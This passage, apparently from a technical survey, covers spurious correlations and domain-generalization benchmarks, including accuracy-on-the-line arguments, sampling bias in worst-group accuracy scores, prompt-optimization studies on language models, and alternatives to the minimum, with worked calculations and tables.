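The same arithmetic applies to the training data. Suppose we add a third training environment, equal in size to the other two, and still test on the 10% environment. If colour agrees with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, it agrees in 80% of all the training data and remains a better guide than the digit. If it agrees only 20% of the time there, the overall figure falls to 63% and the digit becomes the better guide, so even ordinary training may favour the digit.

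Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove something more general about training environments, for a model with linear relations and Gaussian noise. They measure how much the spurious features vary between environments by a number $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0$, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. Otherwise, in the case they analyse most closely, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

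$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $k$ the number of stable ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, but doubling $\gamma$ cuts it to a quarter. (The environments must also differ in every spurious direction, or some shortcuts stay hidden however large $\gamma$ is.)

### How far the correlation must fall

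Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, assume that core features influence the label and the label influences the spurious features. Colored MNIST fits this assumption because the digit determines the label, except where labels are flipped, and the label determines the colour. The relation between core features and label stays the same across domains. Predicting the label from spurious features is unreliable because their relation to the label can change between domains.

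A simpler model, with one feature of each kind, shows how large the change must be. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In training, the core feature and the spurious feature both equal $y$ plus independent standard normal noise. The best classifier adds the two features and takes the sign of the sum. At test the core feature behaves as before, but the spurious feature becomes $\nu y$ plus noise with standard deviation $\tau$. The accuracies at test are

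$$\text{both features: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+\nu}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right), \qquad \text{core feature only: } \Phi(1) = 84.1\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Using the spurious feature costs accuracy exactly when $1 + \nu < \sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. If the noise is unchanged ($\tau = 1$), that means $\nu < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$.

| Strength of spurious feature at test ($\nu$) | Both features | Core feature only |
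|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The spurious feature can lose more than half its strength before a model would do better to ignore it. At $\nu = 0.7$, the model is still more accurate than one using only the core feature, even though its accuracy has fallen by 3.6 points, a drop that could be mistaken for a failure of robustness. Extra noise can also make the feature harmful without weakening its average effect. When $\nu = 1$, this requires noise with a standard deviation above $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

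Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, state the requirement in much the same terms. The non-causal correlations must reverse outside the training distribution, or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. In a simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a linear regression on all the features outperformed one on the causal feature alone when the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome, but did worse when that relation changed sign.

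### Accuracy on the line

Real datasets don't come with a known $\nu$. Researchers in domain generalization train models on data from several domains, such as hospitals or camera locations, and test them on a domain the models have not seen. They have proposed many methods for this, some meant to remove spurious correlations. But *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a testbed called DomainBed, ran nine algorithms on seven datasets, and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best of them.

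A second finding makes this more puzzling. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed that models with higher accuracy on new data from the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data. They found this on variants of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images, on wildlife photographs and on a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. Formally, for some slope $a$ and small tolerance $\epsilon$,

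$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f,$$

where both accuracies are on held-out data. The transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. When $a$ is positive, the models lie close to a rising line.

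If shortcuts raise accuracy on training-like data and lower it elsewhere, a plot of test accuracy against training accuracy should slope downward. In Colored MNIST, for example, classifiers that follow the colour on a random share $w$ of the images and read the digit perfectly on the rest have an accuracy of $75\% + 10w$ points on the pooled training distribution. In the usual test set, colour matches the label on 10% of images, and their accuracy is $75\% - 65w$ points, so the classifiers that do best in training do worst at test. If colour matched the label on 78% of test images, their test accuracy would be $75\% + 3w$ points and the line would rise. The slope changes sign at 75%, where colour and digit predict the label equally well.

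### The argument that benchmarks are misspecified

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the field's test sets. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use all the correlations in the training data still generalize well on it. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they checked from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, and conclude that these datasets don't test what people use them to test.

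If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right, ERM's good results on DomainBed are weak evidence about methods that remove shortcuts, because the tests may not penalize shortcuts. They recommend giving priority to datasets without accuracy on the line, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break associations that normally hold. Bell and colleagues address the separate question of whether ERM must fail on a valid benchmark.

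In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy over a whole test set can hide a negative one on part of it. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. Their procedure, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between the two accuracies is as low as possible. The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

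| Dataset | Shifted test domain | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Comments about other identities | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tumour slides) | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
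| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | Another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in four styles) | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000 images. On Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 for the full set and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 images. The bobcats that OODSelect left out tend to be in the middle of the picture in daylight, while the ones it selected are partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

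A search through thousands of examples for a subset with a negative correlation will usually find one, so the controls matter. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used one set of models to choose the subsets and another to measure the correlations. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Class imbalance doesn't explain the chest X-ray result either, since 39% of the selected X-rays and 38% of the full set are labeled "No Finding".

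Better models do worse overall on the 77% subset, but they may do better on many of the individual X-rays in it. Before the transformation by $\Phi^{-1}$, the covariance between a subset's accuracy and training-like accuracy is the average of the covariances for its individual examples, so a minority of strongly negative examples can make the covariance negative for a large subset.

Wrong test labels could also produce some of these examples. A better model is more likely to give the true answer, which counts as an error if the recorded label is wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compared their subsets with the examples that models most often got wrong, and found only a weak correlation in the latter. But the comparison doesn't rule out label errors, because nearly every model fails on those examples, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

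### What the slope depends on

The follow-up weakens the original argument in one respect, because a dataset with accuracy on the line may still contain a good test of shortcuts. A more basic problem is that the slope depends on the models as well as the data.

Suppose that every model evaluated on Colored MNIST with the reversed test set follows the colour on 20% of the images. The models then differ only in how well they read digits. A model that can place 70% of digits in the correct half scores 65% on the training distribution and 50% at test. A model that reads digits perfectly scores 77% and 62%. Training and test accuracy rise together, even though relying on colour lowers the first model's test accuracy by 10 points and the second's by 13. Anyone looking only at the slope would wrongly conclude that the shortcut doesn't lower accuracy on this test set.

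Experiments also show that the relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy depends on which models are compared. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that, with a more varied set of models, some real datasets show patterns other than a rising line, including falling lines, where OOD accuracy drops as ID accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) uses a version of Colored MNIST whose test set has clean labels and a weaker spurious correlation. The line fell for models trained on noisy labels until they fitted every example, but rose for models trained on the same noisy labels and stopped early, and for models trained on clean labels.

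A rising line suggests, but doesn't prove, that a benchmark doesn't penalize shortcuts. A direct check would compare models that differ in their use of one known shortcut but are otherwise similar. This is much easier to do with images of birds pasted onto backgrounds than with hospital records.

### Typical shifts and worst cases

People who build benchmarks from natural shifts can reply that they want to measure typical performance, not the worst case. A conservation group installing a camera in a new forest wants to know how well a model usually does at a new site. If daylight and vegetation help the model there too, using them is sensible. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) argue that a good benchmark for domain generalization should vary the inputs widely while limiting changes in the relation between inputs and labels. *OoD Bench* (2022) draws a similar line between "diversity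 shift", as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches, and "correlation shift", as in Colored MNIST.

The reply is a good one for these datasets. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* similarly argues that, in an earlier comparison by Nastl and Hardt, the relation between the non-causal features and the outcome barely changed, so dropping those features would have discarded useful information. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, a score can be a valid measure of accuracy in typical use without being a valid measure of reliance on shortcuts.

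But it doesn't justify using the same score to decide whether a method removes shortcuts. A claim about typical use also needs a sample of typical places. The standard Terra Incognita split that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used tests on only one camera location, which is weak evidence of how a model will do at another.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods use unlabelled examples to estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data. If they worked on spurious correlations, developers could detect when a shortcut fails without annotating any data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. The methods did well on synthetic corruptions, such as those in altered versions of CIFAR-10, but generally failed on natural shifts.

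There is good theoretical reason to expect these methods to fail when a shortcut reverses. Many of them use the model's confidence. Average thresholded confidence, for example, sets a confidence threshold on labelled validation data and predicts that accuracy will equal the share of test examples above it. In Colored MNIST with equal numbers of each label, half the images are red and half are green in both training and test, so the colour-only classifier's outputs have the same distribution in both. Its accuracy still falls from 85% to 10%, and the drop can't be detected from its outputs alone. Comparing several models doesn't help if they all use colour, because they will agree on every image and make the same mistakes.

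This fits the claim that reversed correlations need their own tests, but Yu and colleagues' results are weak evidence that existing benchmarks are misspecified. The natural shifts they study include PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, whose full test sets show accuracy on the line. Reversed shortcuts can't fully explain a failure that also occurs on datasets like these.

In the tests closest to this subject, Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, Yu and colleagues use only the worst group as the shifted test set. For Waterbirds, the test set therefore contains 642 waterbirds, presumably the ones on land, and no landbirds. One of the ten methods compares the model's predictions with the mix of labels in the validation set, where 78% of the birds are landbirds, and treats a large difference as a sign of low accuracy. But a classifier that wrongly labelled every bird in the test set a landbird would match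 that mix much more closely than a perfect classifier, which would label every bird a waterbird.

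## Statistical studies of the worst-group score

Every worst-group score comes from a finite test set, so it would change a little with new test examples. This sampling noise affects any accuracy figure, but it also makes the lowest of several group accuracies too low on average. The size of this bias depends on the number of groups, the number of examples in each, and how close their true accuracies are.

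### Why the minimum comes out too low

Let $\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_g$ be the measured accuracy on group $g$. Averaged over all the test sets one might have drawn, it equals the true accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}_g$. The lowest measured accuracy can't be higher than the measured accuracy of the group that is truly worst, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_g\Big] \;\le\; \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g.$$

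The left side is strictly smaller whenever chance can push some other group below the truly worst one.

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% on every group, and each group has 200 test images. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200}$, or 2.8 points. Under a normal approximation, the lowest of four measured accuracies is on average 1.03 standard errors below 80%. The average gap is 1.42 standard errors for eight groups and 1.77 for sixteen.

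| Groups | Expected minimum, 200 images per group | Expected minimum, 800 images in total | Standard deviation of the minimum, 200 per group | Standard deviation of the mean over groups, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 8 | 76.0% | 74.3% | 1.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 16 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |

The third column is more realistic for anyone dividing an existing test set more finely. Increasing the number of groups from four to sixteen lowers the expected worst-group score by seven points, even though the classifier is equally good on every group.

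The bias nearly disappears when one group is far worse than the rest, because chance then rarely changes which group is lowest. Successful mitigation methods are therefore at a slight disadvantage, since they bring the groups' accuracies closer together. For example, if ERM's true accuracy is 60% on one of four groups and 90% on the others, and a mitigation method's is 80% on all four, then with 200 images per group their expected scores are 60% and 77.1%. A true gain of 20 points appears as about 17. The effect is small on Waterbirds because the groups are larger. If the ordinary network's true accuracies on the two minority groups were the measured 72.6% and 73.3%, its expected score would be about 72.1%.

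In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied classifiers that output a set of possible labels, calibrated to include the true label 90% of the time in every group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the average over groups was 90.2%, but the minimum over the four groups averaged 87.3%. To find out whether the calibration had failed, they simulated a procedure that was valid by construction, using the same group sizes. Its expected minimum was 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, close to the observed values of 86.6% and 88.0%. Most of the shortfall from 90% therefore came from taking a minimum.

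Researchers usually report an average over several training runs, with an error bar for the variation between them. This doesn't remove the error that comes from a small test group, because all the runs share one test set. If the 642 waterbirds on land happen to be unusually hard to classify, they are hard in every run. The score also depends on whether the worst group is chosen before or after averaging. If one run scores 70% and 80% on two groups and another scores 80% and 70%, the average of the two minimums is 70%, but the minimum of the two averages is 75%. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which uses a loss rather than an accuracy, takes the worst group within each run before averaging and warns that the result differs from the worst of the displayed group means. Readers usually can't tell from a paper's table alone which order it used.

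### How precise is the smallest group?

CelebA's worst group is usually blond men, and the test set has few of them. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,749 images in the smallest group across the whole dataset. The training set has 1,387 of them, leaving 362 for the validation and test sets, which are almost equal in size. The test set appears to have 180, because the worst-group accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues reported on CelebA (41.1%, 37.8% and 86.7%) match 74, 68 and 156 correct answers out of 180.

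With 180 images in the group, each image counts for 0.56 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 80.9% to 90.9% for strongly regularized group DRO, which scored 86.7%, and from 34.2% to 48.4% for default ERM, which scored 41.1%. The intervals are far apart, so group DRO clearly beat ERM here, but intervals this wide are not precise enough to rank two methods that both score in the high eighties.

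Two methods can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on 20 of the 180 blond men and one is right on 13 of those, its accuracy is 3.3 percentage points higher. But if the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

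The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors, is unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 83.9% to 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same problem in tests for differences between subgroups. When a subgroup is small and its estimated proportion is extreme, the usual variance formula understates the uncertainty, so the test finds too many differences. The paper proposes a Bayesian test for such cases.

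Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how large a test set must be to confirm a difference between two groups. If a system that decides which noun a pronoun refers to is 5 points more accurate on sentences with stereotypical gender roles, confirming the difference with 95% confidence takes 11,903 examples. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for measuring this kind of difference, has 3,160 examples, enough to confirm only differences of 9.75 points or more.

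Those figures are pessimistic because they rest on Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any bounded distribution, and on the largest possible variance. In an ordinary comparison of two equal-sized groups, both with accuracy near 50%, a measured gap of 5 points would be significant with about 1,540 examples in total. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size would require about 3,140, nearly all of WinoBias. Even so, a group of 180 is far too small to confirm a difference of a few points from another group.

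### Gaps between groups are biased too

Some studies report the spread of accuracies over groups instead of the minimum, for example the gap between the best and worst. Noise inflates such measures, since it spreads out the measured accuracies even when the true ones are equal. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them and found all six biased upward. For the variance between $K$ groups, they derived the size of the bias exactly:

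$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{measured variance}\big] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s accuracy. They also simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. The bias of every measure grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age bands simply because there are more languages.

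Subtracting an estimate of the second term corrects the variance. But Lum and colleagues found that this correction fails when combined with the bootstrap, a common way to get confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement. The measured accuracies already contain noise, and resampling adds more. In simulations with 100 groups of equal true accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value of zero. When the correction accounted for both sources of noise, over 99% of the intervals contained zero.

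They then applied the method to income predictions from US census data, where the smallest age band holds 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate between age groups and between racial groups, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

The same thing happens to a bootstrapped minimum. In the example with four groups at 80%, the measured minimum averages 77.1% and the bootstrapped minimum about 75.9%. No equally simple correction exists, because the bias of a minimum depends on the unknown gaps between the true accuracies.

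### Choosing the best method and the worst group

A paper that compares many methods usually highlights the one with the highest worst-group score. Noise biases that score upward when researchers select the best method and downward when they select the worst group. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the combined effect. They studied prompts for language models rather than training methods, but the same two selections occur whenever researchers choose among trained models.

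A prompt optimizer starts from a hand-written instruction, the seed prompt, and searches for a better one. Marchenko and Somov ran several optimizers and also tested eleven one-line edits of the seed prompt that changed only how strict it was in unsure cases. They used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, to answer the prompts. The three tasks, all binary, were CivilComments, grouped by its eight identities; MultiNLI, reduced to "contradiction or not" and grouped by ten genres of text instead of negation words; and a multilingual task, judging whether comments in six languages are toxic. Each test set had the same number of examples for every combination of group and label.

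Their score for a group was its balanced accuracy, $\mathrm{BA}_g$. For $N$ prompts $S_1, \dots, S_N$ and a seed prompt $S_0$, the gain that a comparison would normally report is

$$\widehat{\Delta}_{\max} = \max_{i \le N}\Big[\min_g \widehat{\mathrm{BA}}_g(S_i) - \min_g \widehat{\mathrm{BA}}_g(S_0)\Big].$$

To find out how large this would be if no prompt were truly better than the seed, they redrew the test examples 4,000 times, using the same redrawn examples for every prompt. For each redraw, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its gain in that redraw, which leaves only the noise, and recorded the largest difference among the $N$ prompts. The average of these largest differences is the gain to expect from chance alone.

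| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with the seed | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Average best gain from chance alone | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 95th percentile of that gain | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Probability of a gain this large by chance | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
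| How often the worst group stays the worst when redrawn | 47% | 91% | 93% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts did worse than would be expected from chance alone. After a correction for testing many prompts at once, worst-class accuracy rose significantly for 14 prompts and fell significantly for 17, but balanced accuracy on the whole test set did not rise significantly for any. The prompts mostly changed how readily the model called a comment toxic, without making it better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

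Only MultiNLI's best gain was clearly more than noise. Chance contributed less there because one genre was the worst for every prompt, so the prompts shared much of their noise, and it partly cancelled when they were compared. On CivilComments, four different identities were the worst for at least one prompt, so many comparisons were between different groups of comments. A rough calculation that treats the gains as independent fits CivilComments but not MultiNLI. The largest of 36 independent draws averages 2.1 standard deviations above zero. The gains on CivilComments had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which gives 2.7 points, the figure Marchenko and Somov found. The same calculation for MultiNLI gives about 2 points, but the actual figure was 1.4.

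### When the worst group changes

On the multilingual task, the largest gain could have been due to chance, but one language improved significantly. The table shows balanced accuracy under the seed prompt and under a prompt found by GEPA, an optimizer that revises prompts based on their errors.

| Language | Seed prompt | GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Russian | 97.2% | 96.0% |
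| Hindi | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| Arabic | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| German | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| Amharic | 72.1% | 78.2% |
| **Minimum** | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Amharic, initially the worst language, gained 6.1 points. But German then became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. The worst-group score can't rise by more than the initially worst group's score, and it rises by less whenever another group becomes the worst.

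The GEPA prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments at a false-alarm rate of 29%, while the best one-line edit caught 76% at 30%, so the improvement was more than a change in strictness.

Whether the 2.4-point gain in the minimum is misleading depends on whether accuracy on German really fell. Marchenko and Somov treat the decline as noise because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing six languages, though the uncorrected interval (a loss of between 0.2 and 6.2 points) just excludes zero. If German didn't really change, the true minimum rose from 72.1% to 77.7%, more than twice the recorded gain. If German did get worse, 2.4 points is a fair estimate of the improvement in the minimum, and reporting only the gain on Amharic would omit the loss on German. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both the gain in the minimum and the gain on Amharic. The choice between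 them can affect how prompts rank, since a second GEPA prompt gained more in the minimum (3.4 points) but less on Amharic (5.5 points).

### The same examples in random groups

To isolate the effect of the number of groups, Marchenko and Somov kept the same MultiNLI examples and model answers but divided the examples at random into equal groups. Of the 22 optimized prompts, 17 showed a significant gain when the whole test set was one group, and none did when it was split into ten. The average size of the differences between the prompts and the seed did not change, but each of the ten groups had only a tenth of the examples, so the confidence intervals were wider. Their width grew roughly with the square root of the number of groups.

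A paper that divides its test set into ten groups may report no improvements while another paper reports many, even if both have the same answers to the same examples. Random groups are an extreme case because their true accuracies differ only by chance. With the ten real genres, two prompts still improved significantly. Those genres are meaningful to readers, though not necessarily in a causal sense.

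CivilComments and the multilingual task showed no significant gain with any number of random groups, including one. Using fewer groups made real differences easier to detect but did not create differences where there were none.

### Other models, seven checks and the limits of the study

Four prompts significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group where it was initially lowest. Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on two other models, which had about the same overall accuracy as Gemma and were least accurate on mostly the same groups.

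| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, first run, Amharic | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, second run, Amharic | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE (another optimizer), MultiNLI's "verbatim" genre (magazine pieces about language) | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA, MultiNLI's "verbatim" genre | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over to the other models, where three of the four MultiNLI results were significant losses. Choosing the best prompts on Gemma would make their gains shrink towards zero on new data, but it wouldn't turn them into significant losses, so the prompts were probably fitted to Gemma's particular errors.

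Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks on any reported worst-group gain:

1. Compute worst-class accuracy and balanced accuracy on the whole test set, to find out whether anything improved before the data were grouped.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups.
3. Compare the best gain with the gain that chance would give the best of the same number of candidates.
4. Redraw the test set and count how often the worst group stays the worst.
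5. Try a different number of groups, and report the width of the intervals.
6. Report the gain on the initially worst group alongside the gain in the minimum.
7. Test the winner on another model.

The first six need only saved predictions, so most authors could run them at almost no cost. The seventh cost less than $2.50 per benchmark here. For a training method, the equivalent would be retraining with a different network, which usually costs much more.

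The study used only binary tasks with balanced test sets, most of its results describe a single model, and the multilingual task had only nine optimized prompts. The transfer test rests on only four gains. Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions before collecting the data for their follow-up studies. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. For example, they expected the worst MultiNLI genre to change for at least eight of the 22 optimized prompts, and it changed for none. The failures don't undermine the measurements, but they suggest that it is hard to know in advance how much these problems affect a given benchmark.

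The effect sizes also shouldn't be applied directly to Waterbirds or CelebA. Mitigation methods often improve on ERM by 20 points or more on those benchmarks, which chance can't explain. Noise of two or three points matters when ranking the leading methods, because authors often claim advances of about that size.

### Alternatives to the minimum

Marchenko and Somov prefer to compute balanced accuracy for each attribute value and take the minimum, because the lowest accuracy over combinations of label and attribute can improve at the expense of the other label. On CivilComments, one prompt raised the model's accuracy on harmless comments mentioning Black people by 22 points but lowered the share of toxic ones it caught from 82.4% to 60.8%. Balanced accuracy for that identity went from 67.7% to 67.9%. Across their 36 prompts, the minimum over combinations mostly reflected how often the model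 answered "toxic".

Averaging accuracy over the two labels can cancel out the effect of a shortcut. On a land background, a background shortcut helps with landbirds and hurts with waterbirds. The ordinary Waterbirds network scores 99.3% on landbirds and 72.6% on waterbirds there, for a balanced accuracy of 86.0%. On water, its balanced accuracy is 84.8%. A network that ignored the background and got 85% of every group right would have almost the same balanced accuracy on both backgrounds. The two networks differ much more in their lowest accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background, which is 72.6% for the ordinary network and 85% for the other.

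Another option is to average several of the lowest groups. Marchenko and Somov tested the mean of the worst quarter, and also a smoothed minimum, which gives every group some weight but the low ones more:

$$-\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} e^{-a_g/\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

Here $a_g$ is the group's balanced accuracy, moved towards the average by an amount that depends on the group's size. Stability was tested by splitting each test set in half 100 times, finding the between-prompt differences whose 95% intervals excluded zero on one half, and counting how many had the same sign on the other.

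| Score | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 60.3% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 68.5% | 92.9% | same as the minimum |
| Smoothed minimum | 86.8–89.1% | 97.1–97.2% | 91.6–94.0% |
| Mean over groups | 89.0% | 97.1% | 94.8% |

The smoothed minimum is about as stable as the mean because it stays close to the mean. On CivilComments, the rankings of prompts by smoothed score had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the ranking by the mean, but only 0.60 to 0.69 with the ranking by the minimum. For example, if seven groups score 80% and one scores 70%, the mean is 78.8% and the smoothed minimum, before any adjustment for group size, is 78.1%. A smaller $\tau$ would bring the smoothed minimum closer to 70%, but would also make it noisier.

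When there are many groups, the mean accuracy of the worst quarter is a better compromise. On MultiNLI it was more stable than the minimum and gave a similar ranking of the prompts (a correlation of 0.94). With fewer than eight groups, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, it is the same as the minimum. It is still biased downward. If eight groups of 200 images each all have a true accuracy of 80%, its expected value is 76.8%, compared with 76.0% for the minimum.

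Averaging the scores of the few worst groups may be most useful for model selection, where validation sets often contain few minority examples. Mussard and colleagues built image datasets with up to 144 groups by repainting photographs in different styles. On a texture dataset, they tuned group subsampling by either the worst group's validation accuracy or the mean of the three worst. With 16 or more groups, tuning by the mean produced models with higher worst-group accuracy on the test set. With 64 groups, even tuning by plain accuracy did slightly better than tuning by the worst group. When several groups score near zero, the worst group's score hardly distinguishes good settings from bad ones.

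Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers Under Prior Shifts*, define a score that runs continuously from the mean to the minimum. It is the lowest accuracy over all mixtures of the groups that stay within a distance $\delta$ of some reference mixture $r$:

$$\min_{q}\; \sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(q, r) \le \delta.$$

If the reference $r$ weights the groups equally, the score is the mean over groups at $\delta = 0$ and the minimum when $\delta$ is large enough. Suppose the distance is the share of the total weight that has to move. The ordinary Waterbirds network then scores 85.4% at $\delta = 0$, 78.7% if a quarter of the weight can move to the worst group, and 72.6% if three quarters can. The score suits a user who expects the proportions of the groups to change somewhat but not completely. However, someone has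 to choose the reference, the distance and $\delta$, and scores from papers that choose differently can't be compared. The score is also still a minimum over noisy accuracies, so the bias returns as $\delta$ grows.

Authors can also keep the minimum and report its uncertainty. *meval*, a software toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen (2025), calculates a Wilson or bootstrap interval for each group, tests for differences between groups, corrects for the number of tests, and lets the user exclude groups below a chosen size. Excluding small groups avoids unreliable estimates, but it may remove the groups that a worst-group score is meant to protect.

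To limit the number of tests, the toolbox compares each group with its complement, the examples that differ from it on every attribute. For example, it would compare women under 25 with men of 25 or over. This comparison would work poorly for spurious correlations. If a user entered bird type and background as the attributes, the complement of waterbirds on land would be landbirds on water. The ordinary network does about equally badly on both, so the test would find no difference.

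Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, propose testing whether a small group's score is consistent with the performance on a larger reference group. For instance, if the reference accuracy is 75%, a group of 100 that scores 80% is at about the 90th percentile of the scores expected by chance, which is weak evidence of a real difference. They also propose stabilizing a small group's results by blending in counts from other groups. This reduces noise but pulls a failing group's score towards the scores of groups on which the model works.

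A test of this kind can also miss a group's low accuracy because the group is small. Suppose the reference accuracy is 90%. If a classifier gets 16 of 20 images right in a small group, the probability of a score that low by chance is 13%, so the test does not flag the group. If it gets 144 of 180 right, which is also 80%, chance does not plausibly explain the low score.

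## Comparisons of many methods under one protocol

A paper that proposes a mitigation method usually compares it with a few others, and the researchers choose the network, the tuning and the validation data. These choices can change a worst-group score as much as the method does. For ERM on Waterbirds, they led two teams to scores of 60.0% and 85.5%. A fair comparison therefore requires retraining all the methods under the same rules.

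Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets under one protocol, in a benchmark called SubpopBench. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, kept the one with the best validation score, and trained it again with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models. The methods start from the same network, usually a pretrained ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text.

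Giving every method the same number of search trials can still favor some methods. On images, ERM has only two hyperparameters to search (learning rate and batch size) and JTT has four, so 16 trials cover ERM's options more thoroughly. The search also leaves out weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, although Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs a strong penalty. This may be why group DRO reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds in this comparison, even with attribute annotations, compared with 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

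### Four types of shift

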